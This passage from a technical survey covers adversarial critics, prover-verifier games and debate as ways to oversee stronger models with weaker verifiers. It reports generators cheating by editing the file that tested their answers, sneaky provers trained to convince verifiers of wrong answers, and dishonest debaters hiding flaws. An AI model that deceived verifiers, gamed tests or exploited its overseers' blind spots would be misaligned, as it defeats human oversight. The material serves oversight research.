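### Keeping the critic up to date

Fanconi and colleagues worry more about a critic that falls behind the generator. If the critic gets only one update per generator update, they argue, its rewards become noisy and the generator can exploit them. They give the critic three updates per generator update and a learning rate that starts at twice the generator's. This resembles a two-time-scale rule, but the extra updates require more computation.

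Both R-AIRL and VARL store old outputs in a replay buffer so that the critic can still detect faults the generator has stopped producing. R-AIRL keeps only the 50 most recent batches. VARL draws half of the discriminator's generated examples from recent outputs and half from a random sample of the whole run. Suppose a fault appears only between steps 30 and 50, and training has reached step 200. If each step adds one batch, R-AIRL's buffer no longer contains the fault. In VARL, outputs from those steps still make up about 5% of the discriminator's generated examples, if the whole-run sample draws equally from every step.

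Neither paper compares training with and without replay. The best evidence for replay comes from Ma and colleagues' distillation experiments, where replay mostly kept the discriminator's accuracy from falling below chance.

In the number puzzle with a flawed verifier, VARL's generator began to cheat around step 30 by editing the file that tested its answers, but the rate of cheating soon fell back almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the co-trained discriminator learned to recognise it as the generator's work. Cheating fell even though about 10% of the example solutions also cheated.

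VARL's final cheating rate was 1%. Without the discriminator, it was above 96% at every strength of KL penalty tested. The penalty compares the generator with its reference model one token at a time, so it can do little to discourage a cheating answer that shares most of its tokens with an honest one. The VARL paper cautions that the method will not always prevent cheating, and reports that engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

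### Limiting the reward

A critic's probability $D$ can be turned into a reward in several ways. R-AIRL uses the log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, which have no upper or lower limit. VARL uses $D$ itself because it multiplies the critic's reward by a verifier's verdict, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With log-odds, a correct answer that the critic scores at 0.01 would get −4.6 and a wrong answer would get 0, so the generator would do better by answering incorrectly. With $D$, the correct answer gets 0.01, which is still higher than the wrong answer's 0.

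Damani and colleagues compared multiplying the two signals with adding them on two tasks. Multiplying gave much better results in the number puzzle, where a cheating answer that the discriminator detects still earns about 1 if the signals are added but almost nothing if they are multiplied. The two versions did about equally well in bug fixing, where small edits tend to score well with the discriminator without conflicting with the tests.

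R-AIRL clips its log-odds, so a single extreme score cannot dominate an update. With a limit of 5, the critic can still distinguish probabilities between 0.7% and 99.3%. In a test on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter generator, clipping made little difference:

| Limit on the log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 in either direction | 57% |
| 3 in either direction | 54% |
| 5 in either direction | 58% |
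| 10 in either direction | 52% |
| No limit | 58% |

Each figure is uncertain by about 2 points, and the results show no trend. Fanconi and colleagues conclude that clipping is secondary once the rest of their recipe is in place. They did not test replay or the number of critic updates separately. They also used correct answers to choose the best saved version of each model, so the final scores could hide a decline late in training.

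DiDi-Instruct has the most detailed tests, though they concern other parts of the method. With the full method, the student had a perplexity of 38.2 using 16 steps, compared with 38.5 for the teacher using 1,024. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, and lower is better. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, but the student's word choices were almost as varied as the teacher's.

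Training the student on partly masked texts as well as fully masked ones was essential to the full recipe. Removing the partly masked texts raised perplexity with eight steps from 62 to 33,584, but adding them to a bare version of the method lowered perplexity only from 804 to 668. Their value depended on the other parts of the recipe, so a test that removes parts one at a time can give a very different estimate of a part's effect from a test that adds them.

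Zheng and colleagues found that what they call regularisation helped in some settings and hurt in others. Removing it raised perplexity from 62 to 85 with eight steps but lowered it from 38 to 31 with 16. Their tables do not show the separate effects of teacher initialisation, warm-up and clipping.

### Why the recipes conflict

VARL stops updating a critic that is doing well, while R-AIRL updates its critic three times for each generator update. This difference makes sense because only VARL has a separate verifier for correctness. Its discriminator can therefore lag behind the generator without much harm, but a discriminator that rejected everything would also suppress the verifier's signal. In R-AIRL, an outdated critic could reward wrong solutions, and nothing else in the reward would correct it. R-AIRL also divides by the standard deviation within each group, so a critic that gives uniformly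 low scores does less damage.

R-AIRL works fairly well where its critic learns correctness, but a reliable verifier is still better. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter generator reached 89.0% accuracy with exact checking of final answers, compared with 85.8% with the learned critic.

TraceForge restrains its critic's training with a margin, which keeps the scores from becoming too extreme. It also requires a large critic, which is meant to prevent the shortcuts that Wang saw in a smaller one. But the critic doesn't always need to be as large as the generator. DiDi-Instruct's critic has 131 million parameters, while its generator, the student, has 169 million, and the critic stayed smaller when the researchers scaled both up. This critic is mostly a copy of the teacher's network, so it may already have had the features it needed. A larger discriminator also didn't improve Ye and colleagues'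 student.

### What a restrained critic can miss

The main drawback of limiting the critic's slope is that the critic may overlook subtle faults. With a slope limit of 1, two pictures' scores can't differ by more than the distance between the pictures. In a 256-by-256 colour picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of about 44. Drawing an extra finger that changes a 20-by-20 patch by 0.5 moves it about 17. The critic can therefore penalise a slight change in brightness more than twice as heavily as an extra finger, even though a person would mind the finger far more.

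An accuracy threshold can delay the discovery of a new fault. Suppose VARL's discriminator correctly classifies 90% of both human and generated answers, and the generator then starts producing answers with a fault that the discriminator always classifies as human. If the threshold applies to equal numbers of human and generated answers and nothing else changes, accuracy stays above 80%, and the discriminator's training stays paused, until the fault appears in about 22% of the generated answers. A fault that stays rarer could persist for the rest of the run.

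## How much weaker than the generator can a verifier be?

As AI systems improve, the people and models that check their work may be less capable than the systems. Checking can still work, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, someone who can't factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors. But the verifier must be able to follow the solution, and a generator trained against a weak verifier may learn to fool it.

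### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this problem into a game based on an idea from complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

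In the game, the prover is the generator. It sends a message $z$ about a problem $x$ whose correct answer $y$ is yes or no. The verifier then gives each answer a probability, $p_v$. The two players minimise these losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_v=\mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y\,|\,x,z)],\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(\text{yes}\,|\,x,z)].$$

The verifier is trained to answer correctly, and the prover is trained to convince it that the answer is "yes". Their objectives align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

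The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose half the answers are yes, the verifier can't solve the problems alone, and the prover commits first. If the prover's messages reveal the answers, the verifier might learn to assign "yes" a probability of 99% when it is correct and 1% when it is not, which gives the prover an average loss of about 2.3. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier does best by assigning "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing.

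Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first, before seeing the problem, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound strategies. If the verifier and generator commit at the same time, those strategies are still equilibria, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message. The proofs assume that the verifier is capable of some complete and sound strategy, which is not true of a verifier too weak for the task.

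Anil and colleagues tested the game on small images that each contained a red or blue plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour but could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. They then froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised its messages directly. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" verdicts were still correct. When they did the same to a verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer, none of its "yes" verdicts were correct. They warn against judging a verifier by its accuracy during training, because it may have learned to spot a telltale feature of the prover's false messages.

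### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the game to school maths problems. The prover and verifier were both from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was usually much smaller. Depending on its prompt, the prover played either a helpful role, in which it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it earned reward for convincing but incorrect ones.

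Completeness here means the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, so real networks can only approximate the result.

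Training ran in rounds with two stages:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. A fresh copy of the prover trained against this verifier with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and a small KL penalty. In the main runs, the round ended when the sneaky role's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones.

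The two stages used different problems. Only the verifier's training data carried over between rounds, so a trick that fooled one verifier became a training example for the next. Wolf and colleagues got their best results in iterated RLHF with a similar scheme.

Over the rounds, the sneaky role needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The prover's two roles shared one network, which might have slowed the sneaky one, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the saved verifiers. These attacks also took longer against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computation, no attack on a verifier from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth could still be fooled for several rounds.

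### Verifiers of different sizes

Kirchner and colleagues measured the size of a verifier by the computation used to pretrain it, as a fraction of the prover's.

| Verifier's computation relative to the prover's | What happened in training | Reported legibility |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ (1/10,000) | Training became unstable and produced weak provers | Poor |
| $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1.8}$ (1/1,000 to about 1/63) | The helpful role improved, with similar dynamics at every size | Good at $10^{-3}$, the size in the main human test |
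| 1 (equal) | The prover became accurate, but the verifier stopped becoming more robust | Poor |

If developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, training computation grows with the square of the parameter count. A verifier trained with 1/1,000 of the generator's computation would then have about 1/32 as many parameters, and one trained with 1/63 of the computation would have about 1/8 as many.

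Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to check the solutions. In one published sample, a prover trained against this verifier was asked for the age of a girl's father. It wrote a long passage about introducing "useful notations" and answered 385 dollars.

They suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, which might explain why the equal-sized verifier did not become more robust. The poor legibility could instead arise because a verifier as capable as the prover may be able to work out the answer itself, leaving the prover little incentive to explain its steps clearly.

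None of these explanations has direct support, and poor settings might also have caused the failures. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the $10^{-3}$ verifier and reused it for the other sizes. They acknowledge that better settings might have helped the smallest and largest verifiers. They report no sizes between 1/63 and 1 for this version of the game, so the upper limit could be anywhere in that range. Likewise, the lower limit could be anywhere between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000.

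### Three rewards for the prover

The equilibrium proof puts two conditions on the prover's reward. Any solution that fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful role, incorrect for the sneaky role) must earn more than any solution that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a more convincing one must earn more.

The correctness-gated reward follows this closely. It gives a solution that fits the role the verifier's score, $V$, and any other solution −2, which was in practice lower than any score. The signed relative convincingness reward departs from the theory. It first subtracts the average score of the batch to get $V'$, and then gives

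$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role},\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not},\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the prover writes four solutions whose scores average zero. The table shows what each would earn.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward, helpful | Signed reward, sneaky | Gated reward, helpful | Gated reward, sneaky |
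|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Incorrect, convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

The signed reward breaks the first condition because, in the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution earns less than an incorrect but convincing one. It still worked better in practice than the gated reward. With the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky role needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently, and it fell between the second and fourth rounds.

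The rewards in the sneaky columns may explain this. Suppose the sneaky prover takes the correct, unconvincing solution and changes only its answer, leaving its score at −0.5. The gated reward rises from −2 to −0.5, but the signed reward stays at −1 until the solution also becomes convincing. The gated reward therefore encourages the prover to be wrong first and convincing later. This matches the training curves, in which the sneaky role's accuracy fell quickly while its scores rose more slowly.

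Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles then developed different styles, which gave the verifier a shortcut. If 95% of helpful solutions are correct and 95% of sneaky ones are incorrect, a verifier that only recognises the role is right 95% of the time without checking any maths. To test this, they trained a very small discriminator to tell the roles apart. With the gated reward, it did so easily throughout training. With the signed reward, it was almost perfect by the end of the first round but only about as good as guessing in the last. Gradient starvation may be one reason a verifier settles on style, though this test doesn't measure it. They also caution that the gated reward might have worked with better settings or more rounds.

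The third reward was the verifier's score alone, with no roles. Kirchner and colleagues call this iterative Goodharting because in each round they trained the prover until it over-optimised the score and its accuracy fell below 20%. They then added solutions from all stages of the round to the next verifier's training data.

The verifiers ranged from $10^{-4}$ of the prover's computation to equal size. Over-optimisation generally took longer to appear in later rounds, though the $10^{-3}$ verifier got somewhat worse. Up to $10^{-2}$, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds to withstand 8,000 steps of training. Verifiers between $3\times10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ gained more from the repeated rounds than the smaller ones or the equal-sized one. The improvement only sometimes carried over to attackers trained with the other two rewards.

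### What people could check

Legibility to a small model matters for oversight mainly if it carries over to people. In the main test, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four contractors who did no better than chance. They also excluded about a third of the problems in each round, because all of a prover's sampled solutions to them were correct or all were incorrect.

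The contractors judged the original prover's solutions accurately but struggled after it was trained only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, often solving the same problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

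The game avoided this. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful role's solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they did about as well as with the original prover. Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at judging the sneaky role's solutions, but that result comes from an earlier, potentially flawed pilot, by their own description. In the pilot, ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline.

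The same pilot supplied the human results for the equal-sized verifier and for iterative Goodharting, which brought no significant improvement in people's accuracy. The evidence that the smallest verifier leads to poor legibility is a sample solution. There is therefore much less human evidence that legibility depends on the verifier's size than that the game works at $10^{-3}$.

The game made the prover's solutions more legible but raised accuracy about half as much as training only for correct answers did, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They think this result may overstate the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. One model could instead solve the problem while another turned its working into a clear explanation.

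### A separate translator

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) first trained a solver for correct answers and froze it. A translator then learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them, keeping the same final answer. A sneaky version of the translator had access to the correct answer and argued for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of this game, with the verifier as leader, are exactly the cases where the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound.

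The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, they got these results:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator could stay accurate just by copying that answer, so its accuracy is not evidence that the explanations are any easier to check.

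Kim and Lee did not test legibility on people. They report that the translator's explanations became shorter and better structured, and give an example problem about a library that lent 42 books one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the translator's solution works out 42 and 126, then gives the total as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. The only important difference between these two solutions is the final number, so a verifier has to know that the problem asks for a total.

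They also report stable training, but the published curves cover only the first two of eight rounds. In those rounds, the translator became almost perfectly faithful to the solver, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the second verifier than the first. In the ordinary game, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round. Removing the need to solve the problem seems to prevent that decline, but the curves don't show whether the verifier kept improving in later rounds.

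The 22.3% is an unreliable measure of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee report that Kirchner and colleagues' prover reached about 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone, a much smaller gap. They suggest that their own prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its explanation. A fairer comparison would give the prover the same private working space as the solver.

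### Known answers and later evidence

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers, to label the verifier's training data and to decide whether a solution fits the prover's role. Where oversight matters most, nobody may know the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers would carry over to other problems, but they trained on only one fairly easy set of maths problems and did not test whether it does. Their labels also depend only on the final answer, not the reasoning.

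Kim and Lee's ordinary game appears to be the only published reproduction of the method. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy fell late in the round, and the verifier became harder to fool. By the fourth round, the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one in eight passes through the data. But Kim and Lee used a different training algorithm and verifier loss, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They briefly tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters and saw little improvement in legibility, but no one seems to have repeated the full comparison of sizes. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adapts the helpful and sneaky roles to models that search for evidence, but does not replicate the original experiment.

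The conflict between accuracy and legibility also appears without such a game. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the beginnings of solutions written by 12 larger models and measured how often the small models could finish them correctly. More accurate models tended to write less helpful solutions, but the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate and ranked first. A capable model can therefore write reasoning that weaker models can use. The cause of the correlation is unclear because the 12 larger models differ in so many ways.

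Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, generalise prover-verifier games and test new versions on graph problems and code. They argue that the version Anil and colleagues introduced, and Kirchner and colleagues used, has important theoretical limitations. They also point out that the desired equilibria are hard to reach because they concern worst-case losses, whereas training usually reduces the average loss. For example, a verifier that accepts a false solution to one problem in 10,000 has a very low average loss but isn't sound.

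Some recent studies use a smaller verifier without training either model. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. Haiku rejected 94% of them, and 91% when Sonnet was told that the verifier was smaller and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence. These figures don't show how often Haiku would reject correct answers. Sonnet was also instructed to deceive, not trained to, and a prover trained against Haiku for thousands of steps could find weaknesses that such instructions don't reveal.

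How much smaller than the prover a verifier can be probably depends on the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) cautions that an untrained verifier can reject sound arguments or miss flaws when a question is close to the limit of its knowledge. It reports strong results in chemistry and physics, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation may check school arithmetic well enough but be useless for research mathematics.

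## Do debate and critique games train as their theory predicts?

Debate relies on the idea that a judge who can't follow a whole solution may still be able to check one small part of it. Two AI systems argue about an answer, each trying to show where the other is wrong, until they disagree only about something the judge can settle. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value, the first traces through the function, and the argument narrows to which version of a library the live system uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

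### The argument for debate

The argument for training on debates depends on three premises: optimal play favours the truth, training approaches optimal play, and the judge's errors are not systematic.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei formalised the premise about optimal play. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can reach the right verdict on problems far too hard for it to solve alone, if it watches a suitably structured debate. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can find any flaw in its opponent's argument.

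The premise about training needs separate support, because a proof about the best possible debaters doesn't show that gradient updates will produce them. Even in a game as simple as $V=xy$, the two players can circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

The premise about the judge matters because debaters, like any generator, can learn to exploit the judge's consistent errors. For example, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, although the advocate was right only half the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems their own protocol leaves open.

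### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious problem that had arisen in debate experiments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones, so that its opponent knows the argument contains a flaw but can't find it.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. When the opponent challenges one range, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on. If only one range in each round contains a factor, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-ten chance of choosing it each time. The chance of choosing correctly in all of the first 20 rounds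 is one in $10^{20}$.

An earlier protocol from 2024 avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. Doing so removes the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge needs to see only a small part of the argument.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the opponent's task. The prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses the subclaim whose probability it considers most wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

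Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither player can tell which it is. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw among ten subclaims again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little from a flaw it can't locate.

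The rounds count down from $d$ to 0, and in round $k$ the prover earns

$$r_k=\frac{a_k\,(m_k-\hat p_k)}{\rho^{k}}.$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and $a_k$ is 1 if the prover calls that probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. To get $m_k$, a program draws true or false for each subclaim from the estimator's new probabilities, and sets $m_k$ to 1 if the claim holds given those draws and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces this draw. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

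For example, the estimator might give a claim a probability of 90%, then give its subclaims probabilities that imply 60%. A prover that had called the first estimate too high would earn 0.3 on average, divided by $\rho^k$. The estimator therefore has to be consistent between rounds and agree with the judge at the end. Because the rewards grow as $k$ falls, an honest prover that eventually catches the estimator in an error more than recovers its earlier losses.

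$\rho$ measures how fragile an argument is. If the estimate for every subclaim is off by at most $\epsilon$, the estimate for the main claim is off by at most $\rho\epsilon$. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has $\rho=4$, because many studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof with ten necessary steps has $\rho=10$, because one wrong step invalidates it.

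Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average if its argument is stable in this sense and it can answer every subclaim correctly. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator of limited size can hold its average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where a smaller $\eta$ requires a larger estimator. This limit applies even when the argument is unstable, so the protocol can reject a sound but fragile argument but should not reward an unsound one. The original version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected in a revision dated July 2026.

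### What the proof leaves to training

The equilibrium theorem shows how closely training might have to approach optimal play. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256, or about 0.004, although the reward in a single final round can be close to 1. The theorem guarantees that the prover answers at least 95% of questions correctly if both players are within about 0.00004 of their best possible rewards and the prover's argument is unstable on at most one question in 25,600. Training might also succeed under weaker conditions.

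The protocol makes learning easier than in the original recursive debate. In the original, an opponent who chooses at random among ten subclaims for three rounds exposes a hidden flaw about once in 1,000 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to provide a useful signal, which is 64 in this example.

However, the proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. It constructs one by gradient descent on the true answers, and the paper notes that nobody could run this procedure, because finding the true answers would take exponential computation. The limit on the estimator's size also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

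Real training has to find an estimator some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for every prover update, because the prover is the leader in the equilibrium and the estimator responds to it.

### Guan and Hou's experiment

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried this with language models. The prover and estimator both started from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and two larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages.

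The estimator was updated in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. The estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's labels. The prover trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, and was rewarded for exposing errors in the estimates and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model clearly learned. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model remained almost flat. In runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, Brier scores were also unstable, and prover rewards were near zero.

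Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what gradient training can learn, and that the failure is not merely due to scale. They also report in their abstract that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies. They do not think the results refute the protocol.

The evidence for exploitation is weak. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have earned more reward and moved away from its starting model, but this prover did neither. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations, which gave the prover no more than 20 updates. A flat KL divergence after so few updates could simply mean that the prover had barely trained.

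The training signal was also poor. In a published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. The judge's verdict on the last claim determined the labels for the claims above it, so an irrelevant last claim could mislabel the rest. Guan and Hou describe the rewards as noisy and only weakly related to correctness. If the three debates they ran on each question earned similar rewards, GRPO would also have had little to learn from, as with any critic whose scores hardly vary.

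The experiment didn't test obfuscation either, because the debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou report no accuracy on held-out questions and no results for the two baselines they describe, direct answering and ordinary debate. They also don't say how many subclaims were true, so an accuracy of 0.6 might be no better than always giving the more common answer.

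To show a structural mismatch, an experiment would need reliable labels, a well-calibrated estimator and a prover that learns but ends up with a bad strategy. Guan and Hou suggest most of the necessary steps. They would start with claims that a program can check, train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then train the two models together.

### Debate training that helped the judge

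Arnesen and colleagues had more success on the same set of questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue for assigned answers, with one copy defending the correct answer and another the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater made an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then replied in a second speech.

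The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human judgements to reduce its bias towards agreement and make its confidence more accurate. They kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. They first trained the debaters on existing transcripts, then used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more probable relative to the worse one. For each turn, they sampled two speeches and scored them by the judge's expected confidence at the end of the debate. The rewards didn't use the correct answers.

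Over this second stage, the debaters' estimated win rate against an average opponent rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a lone advocate, called a consultant, to convince the judge, but this did not make the judge more accurate.

They also compared four ways of presenting the arguments, averaging over versions of the models from different stages of training:

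| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage therefore came from seeing a case for both answers, not from the debaters' replies to each other. Debates with one speech per side, which allowed no replies, helped the judge as much as longer ones. This is a problem for the theory, which relies on debaters exposing each other's errors.

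Competition seemed to improve what the models learned. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before this stage, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' win rates with the training judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned arguments that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

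The study shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from debates about these stories, so the subject alone doesn't explain Guan and Hou's failure. But Arnesen and colleagues tested an easier game. They assigned the debaters their answers, so the debaters didn't have to choose the true one, and the game had no chain of subclaims. The judge stayed fixed and was able to reason about the arguments, but it lacked information. Debate may help less when the judge has the facts but can't follow the argument.

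Earlier results were mixed. Several experiments with human debaters found no benefit, but one in 2023 found some. The only previous attempt to train language models to debate found no significant increase in judge accuracy. A 2024 study that used debate without training found that debate's advantage on reading questions didn't carry over to other tasks.

### Why a critique model would invent faults

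In many critique games, only one model has to find faults. If it is rewarded whenever it objects, it has no reason to object only when something is wrong. Suppose 80% of a generator's solutions are correct, and the critique model earns 1 when it objects and 0 otherwise. Objecting to every solution earns 1 on average, while objecting only to the incorrect ones earns 0.2. A generator rewarded for avoiding objections then gets 0 for every solution and learns nothing.

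If the critique model instead earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, objecting to everything earns −0.6 on average. However, approving everything earns 0.6, so the rarer incorrect solutions need extra weight, as the rarer correct ones did for *RL Tango*'s verifier.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, deliberately trained a model to invent faults. In their critic-discernment game, a prover solves a maths problem, and a program compares its answer with the known one. A helpful critic then points out a mistake if the answer is wrong, or a misleading critic makes one up if it is right. The prover isn't told which critic it is facing and must decide whether to change its answer. The helpful critic earns reward when the prover corrects a wrong answer, and the misleading critic earns reward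 when the prover abandons a correct one.

After two rounds of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 51.7% of MATH500 problems, up from 49.4%. Its accuracy at judging individual steps in MATH500 solutions improved more, from 55.4% to 67.5%. The first round alone did not improve its results on MATH500, probably because the misleading critic was not yet persuasive enough to give the model useful practice.

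Training with only one of the critics worked less well. The researchers later taught the models to review their own MATH answers. This review raised accuracy by a net 1.4 points for the model trained on the full game, but lowered it by 3.0 points for the model trained without the helpful critic and by 0.5 points for the one trained without the misleading critic. Wang and colleagues suggest that a prover facing only one kind of critic learns either to trust every criticism or to ignore it.

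The results also depended on the training algorithm. The main results came from a method that imitates successful outputs. Training with DPO on the same recorded games instead reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 46.0%, below that of the original model.

### Planted errors

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critique model called the Self-Play Critic to judge individual steps of maths solutions. Its opponent, a "sneaky" generator, takes a correct step and rewrites it to contain an error. Both models start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first learn their roles from examples.

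To check that an error is real, another model tries several times to finish the solution from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. This check leaves out small errors that the model finishing the solution can repair, but it doesn't need people to label each step. The critique model also sees correct steps, so it can't succeed by objecting to everything.

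The sneaky generator also performs worse without the check. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising it for harmless alterations, 12.1% of its alterations defeated the solving model, compared with 25.4% for the normal version after one round.

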